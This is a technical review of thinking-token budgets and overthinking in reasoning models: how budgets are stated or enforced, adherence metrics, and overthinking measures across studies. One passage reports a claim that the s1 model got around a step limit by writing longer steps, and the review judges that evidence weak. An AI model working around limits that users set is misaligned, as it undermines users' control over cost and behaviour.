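# Thinking-token budgets and overthinking in reasoning models

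## Thinking tokens, budgets and how adherence is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. This reasoning tends to raise accuracy on hard problems, but it takes time and money to generate, and much of it adds nothing on easy problems. A thinking-token budget limits how much reasoning a model may write. Researchers study whether models keep to these budgets, how doing so affects their answers, and why models so often overthink, meaning that they continue reasoning after it has stopped improving the answer.

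Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short, common word is usually one token, while a long or rare one may take several. The model generates its output one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) explains that "reasoning" here means only that the model outputs intermediate text that works through the task step by step, and he warns against taking the word literally. This text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, and its tokens are called thinking tokens.

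A marker separates the trace from the answer. In DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, the trace sits between an opening tag and a closing tag. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes rewarding the model for using these tags. The trace continues until the model generates the closing tag, called the end-of-thinking delimiter, so its length isn't fixed in advance. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, that never wrote the closing tag on a fair number of test prompts and kept reasoning indefinitely.

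One response therefore has two lengths, which can differ greatly. On competition mathematics, the model built in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) averaged between 7,000 and 8,300 thinking tokens per problem and about 700 answer tokens. Where the software limits total output, both count toward the same limit, and the reasoning comes first. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with a total limit of 256 tokens. The average trace used all 256, the average answer was zero tokens long, and accuracy was 8.4 percent. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports a similar collapse for the same model and limit on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Accuracy was 18.0 percent with thinking on, under a lenient scorer that could take a number from unfinished text, and 87.5 percent with thinking off. The few thinking responses that finished were all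 correct. Scores like these mostly measure how much room the answer had, which is why Verma recommends counting reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately.

DeepSeek-R1 and many later models learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on code. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of responses, 16 in the training of R1, and the checker scores each one, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative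 result less likely. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the average is 0.25, each correct response gets about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or none is, every score equals the average and the comparison favors none of the responses. In this basic form the score does not depend on length, so a correct answer gets the same score after 10,000 tokens as after 500.

Thinking budgets became a research question soon after reasoning models appeared. According to Raschka, OpenAI's o1 popularized these models in late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with a published training recipe. OpenAI had shown that o1 became more accurate as it reasoned for longer. Guo and colleagues saw responses grow steadily longer as they trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, and conceded that R1 still reasoned too much about some simple questions. In 2025,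 several groups tried to let users control how much a model reasons. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to reason for a length specified in the prompt, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) presented models with a thinking budget that the user sets.

### Four kinds of limit

Papers use the word "budget" for several quite different things, and a result about one of them may tell you nothing about another.

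A stated budget is a limit or target length that the model receives as text. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, added "Think for up to 2048 tokens" to a question. Nothing outside the model enforces the number, so to comply, the model has to keep some track of how much it has written and finish reasoning in time. Some systems insert reminders of the remaining budget as the model writes, a technique that *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) lists among the ways of guiding reasoning length. The reminders make it easier to keep track, but the model still has to stop on its own.

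With an enforced cap, the software running the model counts the tokens and intervenes at the limit. The model doesn't need to know that a limit exists. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) had each model write one trace of up to 2,048 tokens without seeing any budget, then cut that same trace earlier to get results for smaller budgets. Staying within these budgets doesn't count as adherence, because the models had no instruction to follow.

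An enforced cap can limit thinking alone, which leaves room for an answer, or total output. When a Qwen3 trace reaches the user's thinking threshold, the software halts it and inserts a sentence saying that time is limited and the solution has to come now. The model then answers from whatever reasoning it has. Muennighoff and colleagues call their version of this budget forcing, a term that also covers suppressing the end-of-thinking delimiter so that the reasoning continues. A cap on total output ends the response whether or not the model has answered. Both caps can apply at once. In one experiment in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), the software forced the switch from reasoning to answer at points up to 28,000 tokens, and the answer had to fit in what remained of a 32,000-token total limit.

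An effort setting is coarser than a token budget. The user picks a level such as low, medium or high, which influences how long the model reasons without fixing a number of tokens. OpenAI's early documentation said only that lower effort "can" mean fewer reasoning tokens, which Muennighoff and colleagues took as a sign that the company could not guarantee it. By July 2026 OpenAI was selling models with five or six levels each, according to Raschka. Testers can check whether lower levels produce shorter traces, but not whether a response exceeded its level, because a level sets no token limit.

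Users can't always tell whether a product's thinking budget is an enforced cap. *Confucius Code Agent* describes a programming assistant run on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking budgets of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. It reports that the budget did not precisely control the length of the trace and that Claude returned only a summary of its reasoning, so the developers could not plot their results against the true thinking length.

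The last kind of limit applies during training. A rollout is a response that the model writes during reinforcement learning, and a rollout cap is its maximum length. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Budget Internalization* that developers set a cap mainly to save computation, which can grow with the square of the response's length. In their experiments, as in standard practice, a rollout that hit the cap before reaching a final answer received a reward of zero, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. The user never sees this cap, and it doesn't apply when the finished model runs, so it can affect that model only through what the model learned under it. That effect can be large. When Guo and colleagues raised the cap for R1-Zero from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, its responses promptly became much longer.

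### Exact targets and maximums

A length given in a prompt can be a target or an upper limit, and the same trace may satisfy one and fail the other. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a separate version of their model for each. The exact version is meant to match the requested length, so a user can allot a known amount of computation to every problem, but it uses as much on an easy problem as on a hard one. The maximum version may stop early, which suits users who want to limit worst-case computation and don't care about the precise count.

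Using fewer tokens than a maximum allows counts as compliance, but the literature does not apply this rule consistently. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave R1 a "thinking budget" in the prompt and told it to finish within 100 tokens of that figure on either side. This budget is a target rather than a maximum, so an 800-token trace fails a budget of 1,000. It would pass under the "up to" wording in s1.

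Verma's measurements support different conclusions depending on whether the token budget is treated as a target or a maximum. The prompt asked Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning under a given number of tokens, which is a maximum. With 1,024 allowed, the model used 735 on average. Verma records this as a 28 percent undershoot and counts it as evidence that the prompt failed to control the length. It is decent evidence that a user cannot get more reasoning by naming a larger number. But as a test of whether the model respects a maximum, an average of 735 is mostly a good result, and the failures are the 15.7 percent of problems on which the reasoning ran past 1,024 tokens.

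### Measuring adherence

The most direct measure compares the length of a trace with the length requested:

adherence error = (tokens used − tokens requested) / tokens requested

A positive value means the model wrote more than the specified number of tokens, and a negative value means it wrote fewer. The over-budget rate is the share of responses that exceed the limit by any amount.

Suppose a user allows 1,000 thinking tokens, and a model solves five problems with traces of 400, 600, 900, 1,100 and 2,000 tokens. The adherence errors are −0.6, −0.4, −0.1, +0.1 and +1.0. The mean error is zero, the same as under perfect control, because the short traces cancel out the long ones. Yet two of the five traces (40 percent) are over budget, and one of them is twice the budget.

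The right measure depends on whether the user meant 1,000 tokens as an exact target or a maximum. If it was a target, every deviation counts, and the sensible summary is the average size of the errors, ignoring sign. Here that is 0.44, or 44 percent of the budget. If it was a maximum, the three short traces contain no error, and the relevant measures are the over-budget rate and the average overshoot among traces that exceeded the budget, which here is 55 percent.

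Aggarwal and Welleck report a signed mean error. They average the lengths over a whole dataset before comparing the average with the target, so overshoots and undershoots cancel, and the five invented traces would have an error of zero. They also plot the spread of lengths at each target, which shows how much cancelling occurs. Their formula uses the length of the generated output, whereas Muennighoff et al. and Verma count only thinking tokens. The difference is small for long traces, but at a budget of 500 tokens it could determine whether a response passes.

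The s1 paper introduced a further measure, which it calls Control. Its unit is easy to get wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues ran their model on a whole benchmark (30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination) once for each limit they wanted to test, and took the average number of thinking tokens in each run. Control is the share of runs in which this average stays within the limit:

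Control = (runs whose average length is within the limit) / (all runs)

This measure is therefore a share of evaluation runs, not of problems. Treated as one run, the five invented traces average exactly 1,000 tokens, so the run counts as a full success even though two of the traces are over budget.

Control also depends heavily on which limits the experimenter tries. With the budget stated in the prompt, the s1 model scored 40 percent because it stayed within the limit in two of five runs, the two with the highest limits. A model that wrote 7,500 tokens every time, regardless of the instruction, would also score 40 percent on the s1 limits, which double from 1,024 up to 16,384. It would score 100 percent if the limits started at 8,192. The over-budget rate has the same weakness, since any model will stay within a loose enough limit. A fair test needs several budgets, some well below the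 model's usual length, and should report whether the length changes with the budget.

None of these measures is very informative for an enforced cap. Budget forcing scores 100 percent on Control in the s1 paper because the software ends the reasoning at the limit, whatever the model was about to write. Accuracy and the truncation rate are more useful for such caps. Verma defines the truncation rate as the share of responses that stop only because they have reached the cap. Verma varied the cap on total output for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, in non-thinking mode and with everything else held fixed. Every response stayed within the limit at both 256 and 1,024 tokens, but accuracy differed widely. The 256-token cap cut off 59.2 percent of responses, and accuracy was 51.55 percent. The 1,024-token cap cut off 0.2 percent, and accuracy was 93.18 percent.

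## What models do when the budget is stated in the prompt

The simplest way to limit a model's reasoning is to state a token limit in the prompt, which requires no extra training and no access to the software that runs the model. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known early version of this method, called TALE. It adds a limit to the usual instruction to think step by step, as in "Let's think step by step and use less than 50 tokens". Most of the paper's experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI chat model that does all its reasoning in its visible response, so the limit applied to everything it wrote.

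In one example, the model had to add up the hours of a week's after-work activities. It used 258 tokens with no limit, 86 with a limit of 50, and 157 with a limit of 10. All three answers were correct, but both limited responses exceeded their limits. The lower limit produced the longer response, an effect Han and colleagues call token elasticity. They attribute it to the model ignoring a limit it can't meet and going back to reasoning at length.

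That claim is stronger than their own numbers support. The 157-token response was still 39 percent shorter than the unlimited one, so the instruction had some effect. The rebound also doesn't appear in the averages. When Han and colleagues set each question's budget equal to the length of the model's unlimited response, responses averaged 654 tokens. At a quarter of that budget they averaged 245, at a sixteenth 222 and at a thirty-second 223. Average length seems to level off, though individual responses may get longer again. The smallest budgets were probably around 20 tokens, and the model wrote about eleven times as much. Cutting the budget from a sixteenth to a thirty-second saved no tokens and lowered accuracy from 75.8 to 69.2 percent.

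Newer models still overrun very small limits. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt set a target of 15 tokens and the software cut off every output at 20. Of 91,720 outputs, 99 percent ran past 15 tokens. The average length was 19.8 tokens, so the cutoff stopped nearly all of them. These were ordinary outputs rather than reasoning traces, which suggests that the problem with tiny limits isn't specific to reasoning.

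TALE sets a separate budget for each question because a badly chosen one wastes tokens. In the research version, a search starts from the length of the model's response without a limit and keeps halving the budget as long as the model still answers correctly and its response gets shorter. The search requires the correct answer, so it can't help a user with a new question. The practical version asks the model to estimate the minimum number of tokens a complete answer needs, then puts that estimate in the prompt as the limit. For a question about a ship's return journey, GPT-4o-mini estimated 26 tokens and used 68, compared with 271 without a limit.

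Across six sets of mathematics problems, stating a token budget in the prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's average response from 461 tokens to 149, while accuracy fell from 83.8 to 81.0 percent. Accuracy fell most on the harder problems, dropping from 78 to 70 percent on college-level questions, but rose slightly on GSM8K.

These savings are useful, but they don't show that the model keeps to the number. When Han and colleagues doubled the estimated budgets, the average response grew only from 211 to 280 tokens. The number seems to work mostly as a request to be brief, and a plainer request may do as well. The only reasoning model in their tests was OpenAI's o3-mini. On the college-level questions, it averaged 1,164 tokens with the step-by-step prompt, 678 with TALE, and 602 with a prompt that simply called for a direct answer. Its accuracy was between 96.0 and 97.3 percent in all three conditions.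 *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) still uses TALE's estimated budgets as a baseline, along with a prompt that allows five words per reasoning step.

### Limits in tokens, in steps and in words

Muennighoff and colleagues tested three ways of stating a limit to a reasoning model, using the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). For token limits, they first trained the model on the instruction by sorting their 1,000 training traces into length bands and adding the top of the band to each question. For example, a question whose trace had between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens came with the instruction to think for up to 2,048 tokens.

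Even after this training, the stated limit had almost no effect on how long the model reasoned. With limits of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, the model averaged 7,939, 7,158, 8,263, 7,108 and 7,500 tokens. The average was highest at the middle limit, and about 6 percent lower at the largest limit than at the smallest. Accuracy rose with the limit, from 8 problems out of 30 to 12, but this could easily be chance, because each limit was run only once and the model didn't reason longer at higher limits.

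Muennighoff and colleagues attributed the failure to current models' inability to count tokens, so they tried a coarser unit. They split the traces into steps at blank lines and trained a model to write a countdown as it reasoned, with "64 steps left" before one step and "63 steps left" before the next. This meant the model could read the count in its own text instead of tracking it internally. It still exceeded the step limit, and sometimes continued the countdown into negative numbers. The researchers then repeated the test with software that ended the reasoning when the countdown reached zero.

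| Steps allowed | Steps used | Tokens per step | Thinking tokens | Steps used (forced stop) | Tokens per step (forced stop) | Thinking tokens (forced stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 123 | 60 | 7,252 | 16 | 96 | 1,517 |
| 32 | 90 | 70 | 6,277 | 32 | 94 | 2,963 |
| 64 | 80 | 69 | 5,396 | 59 | 80 | 4,636 |
| 128 | 82 | 66 | 5,552 | 78 | 70 | 5,409 |
| 256 | 136 | 56 | 7,551 | 136 | 56 | 7,551 |

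Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the model learned to get around the limit on steps by writing longer steps when it was allowed fewer, which kept its total length about the same. They base this on the average step length, which was 96 tokens with a limit of 16 steps and 56 tokens with a limit of 256. Such a workaround is possible because a limit on the number of steps doesn't restrict how long each one can be.

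The figures support only a weak version of this claim. With the forced stop, allowing sixteen times as many steps produced five times as many tokens, so longer steps made up for only a small part of the cut in steps. Without the forced stop, the token total stayed within a fairly narrow range, mostly because the model took between 80 and 136 steps whatever the limit and the length of a step hardly changed.

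The average of 96 tokens may also reflect early steps being longer than late ones, for example because the model is setting up the problem. The two runs with 256 steps match exactly, which suggests that the forced runs are the same traces cut short. If so, the first 16 steps of the traces in the 16-step condition averaged 96 tokens, and the hundred or so that followed averaged about 54. Cutting a trace short would then raise its average step length even if the model did not adapt to the budget. Comparing the first 16 steps across all five conditions would help distinguish this explanation from adaptation.

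The last method asked for "a short amount of thinking" or a long amount instead of giving a number. On AIME, the model averaged 6,109 tokens with neither prompt, 8,033 with the short one and 9,651 with the long one, so asking it to think briefly made its reasoning 31 percent longer. The short prompt also lengthened reasoning on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 3,510 tokens to 4,177, but shortened it on MATH500, which has easier mathematics problems, from 3,298 to 2,537. The long prompt produced longer traces than the short one on all three benchmarks. Both prompts lowered accuracy on all three, most severely on AIME, where it fell from 50.0 percent with no added prompt to 30.0 percent with the short one.

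Muennighoff and colleagues report Control, the share of runs that meet the limit, as 40 percent for tokens, 60 percent for steps and 50 percent for the short and long prompts. These scores rest on too few runs to rank the methods. Tokens and steps had five runs each and the prompts had two, so one run changes a score by 20 or 50 points. Tokens and steps differ by a single run, in which the model was allowed 64 steps and took 80. That run counted as meeting the limit because the researchers converted the step limit into a token limit at 100 tokens per step, and the model's 5,396 tokens were under the converted limit of 6,400. If the runs were judged by steps, the step method would also score 40 percent.

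The s1 model may also be an unusually poor subject for this kind of test. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) compared it with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model Muennighoff's team started from, on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Qwen followed every instruction in 81.0 percent of the prompts, and s1 did so in 58.0 percent. Two other reasoning models also scored well below the models they came from. Some of s1's trouble with length limits could therefore come from a general loss of instruction-following.

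### A wider range of budgets for DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports a similar result for DeepSeek-R1 on the same 30 problems, although R1 was a much stronger model than s1. The prompt included an instruction to "take the budget very seriously and keep track of it", and the budgets ranged from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens.

R1 used about 8,000 tokens whatever budget the prompt stated. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lengthened the average response by about 20 percent, and raising it to 32,000 added only another 5 percent. The prompt set a target, so using about a quarter of the requested tokens at 32,000 was as much a failure as exceeding the budget at 1,000. Two other wordings gave the same pattern, including one that asked for less than the stated number. Accuracy was also unrelated to the budget. Across all these experiments, the researchers saw R1 mention the budget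 in its response only once.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* offers a different reason from the one in s1. R1's training neither rewarded nor penalized keeping to a requested length, so nothing in it taught the model to do so. When a model misses a budget stated in the prompt, either this or an inability to count tokens could be the cause. In the countdown experiment, the model could see the remaining count and still went past zero, so a missing count can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is limited, though, because s1 learned the countdown from only 1,000 examples, with no penalty for overrunning.

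Later studies of open models reach the same practical conclusion. Zavidnyi and colleagues note that models not trained on stated budgets largely ignore them, and *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* reports much the same for programming tasks.

The problem also occurs when the budget is stated in words instead of tokens. *ReasonIF* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning traces, including word limits. In its opening example, DeepSeek-R1 answers correctly but breaks the word limit in its trace. Many leading models of the time appeared to follow instructions in their main responses but often failed to follow them in their traces. So a model that writes a 100-word summary on request may still fail to keep its reasoning to 100 words.

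### Partial compliance on easier problems

The clearest recent measurements come from Verma, who used GSM8K, where problems need hundreds of tokens of reasoning rather than thousands. In the prompt, Verma asked two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens. Qwen3-8B is a small model that uses all its parameters for every token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B is a larger mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The averages below cover five random seeds.

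| Limit in prompt | Thinking tokens, 8B | Adherence error, 8B | Accuracy (%), 8B | Thinking tokens, 30B | Adherence error, 30B | Accuracy (%), 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | +0.69 | 92.0 | 397 | +0.55 | 97.3 |
| 512 | 667 | +0.30 | 90.0 | 479 | −0.06 | 94.0 |
| 1,024 | 735 | −0.28 | 89.3 | 565 | −0.45 | 96.7 |

Verma reports how often the model exceeded its token limit in two of the six conditions. Qwen3-8B went over on 82.5 percent of problems when the limit was 256 tokens and on 15.7 percent when it was 1,024. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 479 tokens with a limit of 512, but Verma does not give the share of problems on which it went over.

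Verma concludes from these results that both models drift toward a length determined by the problem, overshooting tight limits and undershooting loose ones. He considers the prompted budget ineffective, since raising it did not improve accuracy and lowering it did not reduce cost. He recommends treating the prompt as advisory and enforcing any hard limit in software.

The advice is sound, but the prompt worked better than he acknowledges. It set a maximum, so staying under it counts as compliance, and the average exceeded the limit in only three of the six conditions.

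The claim about cost is too strong. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used 41 percent fewer thinking tokens than it did with a limit of 1,024, and Qwen3-30B-A3B used 30 percent fewer. Accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher at the smallest limit, though Verma attributes the differences to seed noise. A smaller limit would therefore have lowered a user's bill, but the user could not have predicted the bill from the number in the prompt.

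When the stated limit rose fourfold, from 256 to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 1.7 times as long and Qwen3-30B-A3B's 1.4 times. If the problem alone determined the length, it wouldn't have grown at all. The 8B model's reasoning grew by 54 percent between the 256- and 512-token limits, but by only 10 percent between 512 and 1,024. This is roughly what one would expect if a model shortens its reasoning somewhat when the limit is below its usual length and is unaffected by a higher limit. The experiment doesn't include a run with no limit, which would show the usual length.

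Overrunning the limit probably helped on these problems. When the prompt asked for 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B went over in most cases and scored 92.0 percent, against 8.4 percent under the enforced 256-token cap on its total output. Strictly obeying a limit it had no way to meet would have made its answers worse unless it also learned to reason more compactly. The flat accuracy in the table can't be generalized to problems where longer reasoning helps, because both models already solve nearly all of GSM8K, which leaves little for extra reasoning to improve.

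Set beside the AIME experiments, though, Verma's models look fairly responsive:

| Source | Model and problems | Change in stated budget | Change in average reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 256 to 1,024 (4 times) | 1.7 times |
| Verma | Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSM8K | 256 to 1,024 (4 times) | 1.4 times |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 1,000 to 32,000 (32 times) | about 1.3 times |
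| Muennighoff and colleagues | s1 trained on token limits, AIME | 1,024 to 16,384 (16 times) | 0.9 times |

Models may keep to a stated budget on easy problems but not on hard ones. The "short" prompt shortened s1's reasoning on MATH500 and lengthened it on the two harder benchmarks. A plausible reason is that a model can drop checks and restatements from an easy solution and still finish, while on a hard problem it keeps going because it has no answer yet. Comparisons across the rows can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the rows also differ in model, training and wording. Settling the question would take an experiment with one model and one prompt at several levels of difficulty, with budgets set as fractions of the usual length at each level.

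### Frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from open models, and all the models in the table above date from 2025. Comparable tests of the leading 2026 models are scarce. Researchers who study those models usually set a thinking budget through the provider's API rather than stating one in the prompt.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive bias, requested ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several companies' models. GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 tokens at all three ceilings. According to the gateway's documentation, OpenAI's reasoning models accept only an effort level, so the gateway converts the number into one. Apparently all three ceilings became the same level and GPT-5.1 never received the numbers, so the result doesn't show that it ignores token budgets.

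Other studies mostly show that models use little of a generous budget. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), the median turn by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used 420 tokens with a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens per request and 387 with a budget of 4,000. *ReasonLab* (2026) gave four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI a budget of 8,192 tokens for multiple-choice questions, and they used between 7 and 20 percent of it on average. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 tokens whether the budget was 1,000 or 20,000.

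These results don't show how a frontier model responds to a tight limit. Even the smaller budget in the robotics study was about ten times what Claude Opus 5 used in its median turn, so the model could usually stay within it without reasoning less. A useful test would set the budget below the amount of reasoning the model normally does.

Agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools, have the nearest thing to a stated budget in current use. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) puts a token allowance for the whole run into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the task. For xAI's Grok 4.5, a five-dollar budget came to 1,041,660 tokens. The software then reports the remaining allowance at every step, which is probably a sensible precaution. In *Context Language Models* (2026), three models estimated how many tokens their input contained. Hints about the count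 improved their estimates, especially when the hints appeared close to the point where the model had to answer.

The accounting study measures how scores change with the size of the allowance, not whether agents pace themselves to stay within it, and its allowance covers tool use as well as reasoning. It is still an open question whether a frontier model would keep its thinking under, say, 500 tokens because a user asked, but this should be easy to test. The logs in *ReasonLab* record how many reasoning tokens each model used on each question, so a test would need only a set of problems, a few limits below each model's usual length, and a run with no limit for comparison.

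## Overthinking and how it is measured

A token budget can save money without lowering accuracy only if some of the reasoning it removes was unnecessary. The first detailed study of such reasoning, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), tested models on the sum 2+3. Reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as conventional language models to reach the same answer. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, reached 5 within 39 tokens and then wrote another 862. It solved the problem 13 times in all, splitting the sum into smaller steps, counting objects, checking the result by subtraction, and converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

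### Reasoning after the first correct answer

Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems: ASDiv, which is at elementary-school level, GSM8K and MATH500. Another language model divided each response into solutions, a solution being any stretch of text that states an answer. Most responses contained two to four. The researchers then calculated what they call outcome efficiency:

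outcome efficiency = average of (tokens up to the first correct answer / all tokens in the response)

A response with no correct answer counts as zero. In the addition example, outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3 percent. On the three problem sets it was between 42 and 52 percent for both models, so about half of a typical response came after the first correct answer.

Solving a problem again may be worthwhile if the method is new. Chen and colleagues also measured process efficiency, the share of tokens in solutions whose strategy hadn't appeared earlier in the response. GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions for 2+3 into seven strategies, and the first use of each made up 323 of the 901 tokens, or 35.8 percent. On the problem sets, process efficiency was between 62 and 71 percent. The second solution often rechecked the first by the same method, while the third was more likely to use a new one.

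The study's best-known figure is that, among responses containing a correct answer somewhere, the first solution was correct more than 92 percent of the time. Fewer than 8 percent of those responses needed a later solution to get the answer right. The figure isn't an accuracy rate, because it excludes responses that never reached a correct answer. Both models also wrote more solutions for easier problems. R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.9 on the two hardest, although the hard problems took more tokens overall.

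Outcome efficiency ignores how long a model takes to reach its first answer. A model that wrote 5,000 tokens before answering 2+3 and then stopped would score 100 percent. Comparing reasoning models with conventional ones helps reveal such waste. On ASDiv, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 742 tokens and got 96.9 percent right, while Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model from Meta, averaged 166 tokens and got 95.6 percent right. On MATH500, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 2,408 tokens and got 93.0 percent right, while Llama-3.3-70B averaged 553 tokens and got 75.4 percent right. The longer responses improved accuracy very little on elementary problems and possibly a lot on competition problems, though these two models differ in more than whether they reason.

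### Excess over the shortest correct response

A response can also be compared with the shortest correct response to the same question. Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, did this for 13 models on MATH500, GPQA and a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic. Their main measure is a number of tokens:

global overthinking score = average over questions of (the model's average response length − the shortest correct response from any model)

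One score for overthinking counts excess tokens, so if a model averages 3,000 tokens on a question that some model once answered correctly in 400, the excess is 2,600. A second score, called local, is the gap between a model's own longest and shortest responses to a question. It measures inconsistency more than waste, since a model that always wrote 10,000 tokens would score zero.

The eight conventional models had global scores between 90 and 1,755 tokens, while the five reasoning models scored between 3,698 and 11,248. Pu and colleagues then tried to reduce the excess with ThoughtTerminator, the software that gave the paper its name. It estimates how many tokens a question needs and, at least every 250 tokens, inserts a message with the number left. If the model hasn't answered by the deadline, the software forces an answer.

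| Model | Global score | Accuracy (%) | Global score with ThoughtTerminator | Accuracy with ThoughtTerminator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 3,698 | 80 | 693 | 79 |
| QwQ-32B | 11,248 | 94 | 1,021 | 80 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,262 | 50 | 882 | 80 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4,001 | 73 | 948 | 81 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5,755 | 92 | 1,148 | 80 |

(The last three are small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.)

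QwQ-32B had the worst overthinking score and the best accuracy. Removing 91 percent of its supposed excess lowered its accuracy by 14 points, so some of that reasoning must have been useful. The smallest model gained 30 points, perhaps because forcing it to stop produced answers when it would otherwise have rambled on. The reminders seem to help somewhat. When Pu and colleagues compared them with an unannounced cutoff on the smallest model, the two did about equally well on GPQA and ZebraLogic, but the reminders did 6 percent better on MATH500 and 18 percent better on very easy mathematics questions.

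A lucky guess can also set the baseline in the global score. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses in 20 tokens will be right a quarter of the time. In ten attempts, it has a 94 percent chance of guessing correctly at least once. The baseline would then be 20 tokens, even though a model that always stopped there would usually be wrong. Testing more models or sampling more responses can lower the baseline but never raise it.

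Luck matters less on questions that any model can answer, but the usual benchmarks contain few of them. Pu and colleagues therefore wrote DUMB500, a set of 500 questions that people can answer without effort, covering basic mathematics, casual conversation, simple programming, and everyday tasks such as paraphrasing. On the mathematics questions, models that wrote more were no more accurate. With ThoughtTerminator, all five reasoning models wrote far less on DUMB500 and did about as well or better, measured by whether at least one of ten responses was correct. Most of the extra text that models write on easy questions therefore seems to be unnecessary.

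In the other three areas, models that wrote more scored lower. For conversation and everyday tasks, this is weaker evidence than it seems because the graders check for conciseness, so a long answer can lose marks for its length alone. The programming questions don't have this problem because a program runs each answer against test cases.

### Cutting one trace at every step

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses step-wise truncation probing, which examines a single trace at many points instead of comparing one response with another. The model writes a complete trace, and software divides it at blank lines into steps of roughly 256 tokens. At each boundary, the software keeps the reasoning up to that point, closes the trace, and has the model answer 16 times. The share of correct answers is the accuracy at that point.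 The software repeats this with no reasoning and with the full trace.

The reference point is the shortest part of the trace that achieves the best accuracy. Two measures follow from it:

overthinking ratio = 1 − (thinking tokens at the reference point / thinking tokens in the full trace)

accuracy degradation = accuracy at the reference point − accuracy with the full trace

Suppose a 2,000-token trace gives these results:

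| Thinking tokens kept | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 16 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 13 |

The best result is 14 out of 16, or 87.5 percent, and the trace first reaches it at 1,000 tokens, so the overthinking ratio is 50 percent. Accuracy with the full trace is 81.25 percent, a degradation of 6.25 percentage points. These numbers are quite sensitive to individual answers. If one more answer were correct at 1,500 tokens, the reference point would move there, the ratio would fall to 25 percent, and the degradation would double to 12.5 points.

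Guan and colleagues applied the method to 963 questions from AIME, MATH500, GPQA and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Six open models each generated 16 traces per question.

| Model | Average thinking tokens | Accuracy (%) | Overthinking ratio (%) | Accuracy degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4,963 | 76.6 | 41.1 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10,970 | 74.0 | 70.5 | 9.1 |
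| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 10,031 | 83.0 | 74.4 | 5.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,548 | 58.9 | 66.7 | 13.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7,576 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 9.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 7,598 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 8.9 |
| Average | 8,281 | 71.8 | 64.3 | 9.0 |

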